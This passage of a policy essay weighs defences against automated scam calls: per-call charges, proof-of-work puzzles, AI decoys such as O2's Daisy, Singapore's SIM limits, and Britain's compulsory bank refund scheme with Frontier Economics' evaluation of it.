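Other proposals try to restore the cost that once kept attackers scarce. The simplest is a charge on each call, but the 10 cents considered earlier wouldn't be enough. If one call in 100 earns $100, the charge would have to exceed 61.5 cents to make ViKing's calls unprofitable, and a household that made 100 calls a month would pay about $62. Email has the same problem on a larger scale. In conference slides from 2004, Laurie and Clayton estimated that a one-cent charge would cost $91 billion a year.

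A computational puzzle requires the sender to use computing time instead of paying money. In the best-known version, the sender's computer tries one number after another until a digest of the recipient's address, the time and that number begins with k zeros in binary. This takes about 2ᵏ attempts on average, and the recipient can check the answer by computing one digest.

The classic refutation is Laurie and Clayton's *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), which calculates how hard the puzzle would have to be to make spam unprofitable. A spammer's computer cost about $1 a day to run, and the spammer would want another $1 in profit. Spammers had once been able to charge 0.1 cents an email, and at that price they would need to send 2,000 emails a day. To keep them below that number, each puzzle had to take 43 seconds.

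Spammers would buy machines that solved puzzles four times as fast as ordinary ones, leaving about an eightfold margin over the 60 or so genuine emails the average computer sent each day. They could also use other people's computers. If they hijacked a million machines, keeping spam down to 1 percent of email would mean limiting each machine to 250 messages a day, with a puzzle of nearly six minutes for each message.

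Honest people don't send email evenly through the day, so requiring a computer to solve a puzzle for every email would delay some of them. Using records from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, Laurie and Clayton found that the easier of two puzzles would delay 5 percent of genuine senders and the harder one 13 percent. They concluded that a puzzle on every email couldn't work. Cynthia Dwork, who co-invented the idea in 1992, agreed that hijacked machines made it unusable, according to CircleID.

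Puzzles would work even worse for scam calls, because each call is worth far more than a spam email. At $1 a day for a computer, 61.5 cents buys almost 15 hours of computing, and every honest caller would have to wait that long. Requiring puzzles only for first contact between strangers would spare friends and family. Laurie (2004), in *Proof-of-work analysis*, accepted that this might change the calculations for email but said it introduced many complications. For phone calls, clinics, couriers and others with good reason to ring a stranger would still have to solve the puzzles.

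Defenders can also waste the scammer's time. In 2024 the British phone company O2 introduced Daisy, an AI "grandmother" that keeps scam callers talking. A human caller can't talk to a real victim while talking to Daisy, but a gang using software can open another line. If one ViKing call in ten reached a decoy that held it for ten minutes, the average cost of a call would rise from 38.5 to about 56 cents. But the decoy's operator would pay for those minutes too, and the gang could program its software to hang up sooner. Decoys are more useful for getting the scammer to name the bank account where the money should go, because the bank can then close it.

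Phone numbers are also harder for scammers to multiply than conversations. In February 2026 Singapore limited each person to ten SIM cards on monthly contracts across all phone companies. This rations calls much as personhood credentials would. A gang that wanted 30 lines would need only three subscribers, so the limit works only if the companies also close lines that scammers use. The police and phone companies shut down more than 47,500 lines in the first half of 2026, and 1.3 million subscribers had chosen to block all calls from abroad.

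Scams that began with a phone call fell 49 percent from a year earlier, to 1,631 cases. The police say that scammers are moving to online platforms, but cases that began on social media fell by 24 percent and those on messaging services by 2 percent, so this shift can't account for the whole decline in phone scams.

Companies that sell synthetic voices could be required to check who their customers are and to refuse to clone a voice without its owner's consent. These requirements would target the largest part of ViKing's costs. Like closing criminals' accounts, they would raise a gang's costs only while paid voices remained clearly better than downloadable ones.

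### Who should bear the loss

Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund customers who are tricked into making a domestic transfer, up to £85,000 a claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. In June 2026 Britain was still the only country with a compulsory scheme for such scams, according to Seers in Reuters. The receiving bank's share matters most against software callers, because it gives banks a reason to find and close mule accounts, which remain scarce even when scam calls cost little to make.

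In its evaluation of the scheme for the regulator, Frontier Economics estimated that losses to the covered scams fell by 21 percent, or £73 million a year. The table compares the periods before and after the rules.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scam losses per £1 million sent | £181 | £116 |
| Scam payments per month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
| Share of losses refunded | 54% | 65% |
| Yearly losses to scam payments abroad | £21 million | £60 million |
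| Yearly scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges | £59 million | £153 million |

The last two rows compare 2023 with 2025 for payments outside the refund rules. They suggest that some thieves moved to those payments, although cryptocurrency scams were already growing, and the 21 percent estimate already includes many of them.

Banks' reported losses rose over the same period. Seers gives a 19 percent increase in 2025, to £576.4 million. The banks' figures go by the date a bank closed the claim, whereas Frontier Economics' evaluation went by the date of the scam and counted only scams that victims reported within six months. Victims can take 18 months to report an investment scam, so the evaluation misses many of these. Its evidence is therefore weakest on long deceptions, which agents could make much cheaper to run.

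The five receiving firms that had the highest fraud rates before the rules took effect later cut those rates by 52 to 94 percent, while the five that had the lowest cut theirs by 23 percent at most. Frontier Economics takes this as a sign that the refund duty worked, since the firms with the highest rates had the most to lose. Some of the difference may be chance, because firms with unusually bad figures in one period tend to improve in the next. But interviews support Frontier's interpretation, and one firm called the duty "the main driver behind the investment".

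Banks spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, less than the £73 million fall in losses. The evaluation found no evidence for critics' prediction that customers would become careless if they expected refunds. However, only 24 percent of consumers knew about the scheme, so the evaluation hardly tested the prediction.

The industry's main objection, made by the banks' trade body UK Finance, is that only banks refund victims although most scams start online or by phone. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) calls for stronger duties on the largest social media platforms. The objection is self-interested, but a bank usually sees only the last step of a deception that may have run for months on another company's service.

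Singapore's banks and phone companies may have to share the losses from certain scams if they fail to meet their obligations, according to *Banks and telcos to be accountable to victims of scams* (Tham, 2024). Those obligations focus on money that leaves an account without the customer's knowledge, but most scam victims in Singapore send the money themselves.

In August 2026 the government issued stricter anti-scam codes for online platforms, and it has proposed penalties of up to S$10 million for breaking them. Meta's Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram accounted for 34 percent of scam cases in the first half of the year. If their share of the losses was similar, it came to about S$140 million in six months, or 14 times the maximum penalty.
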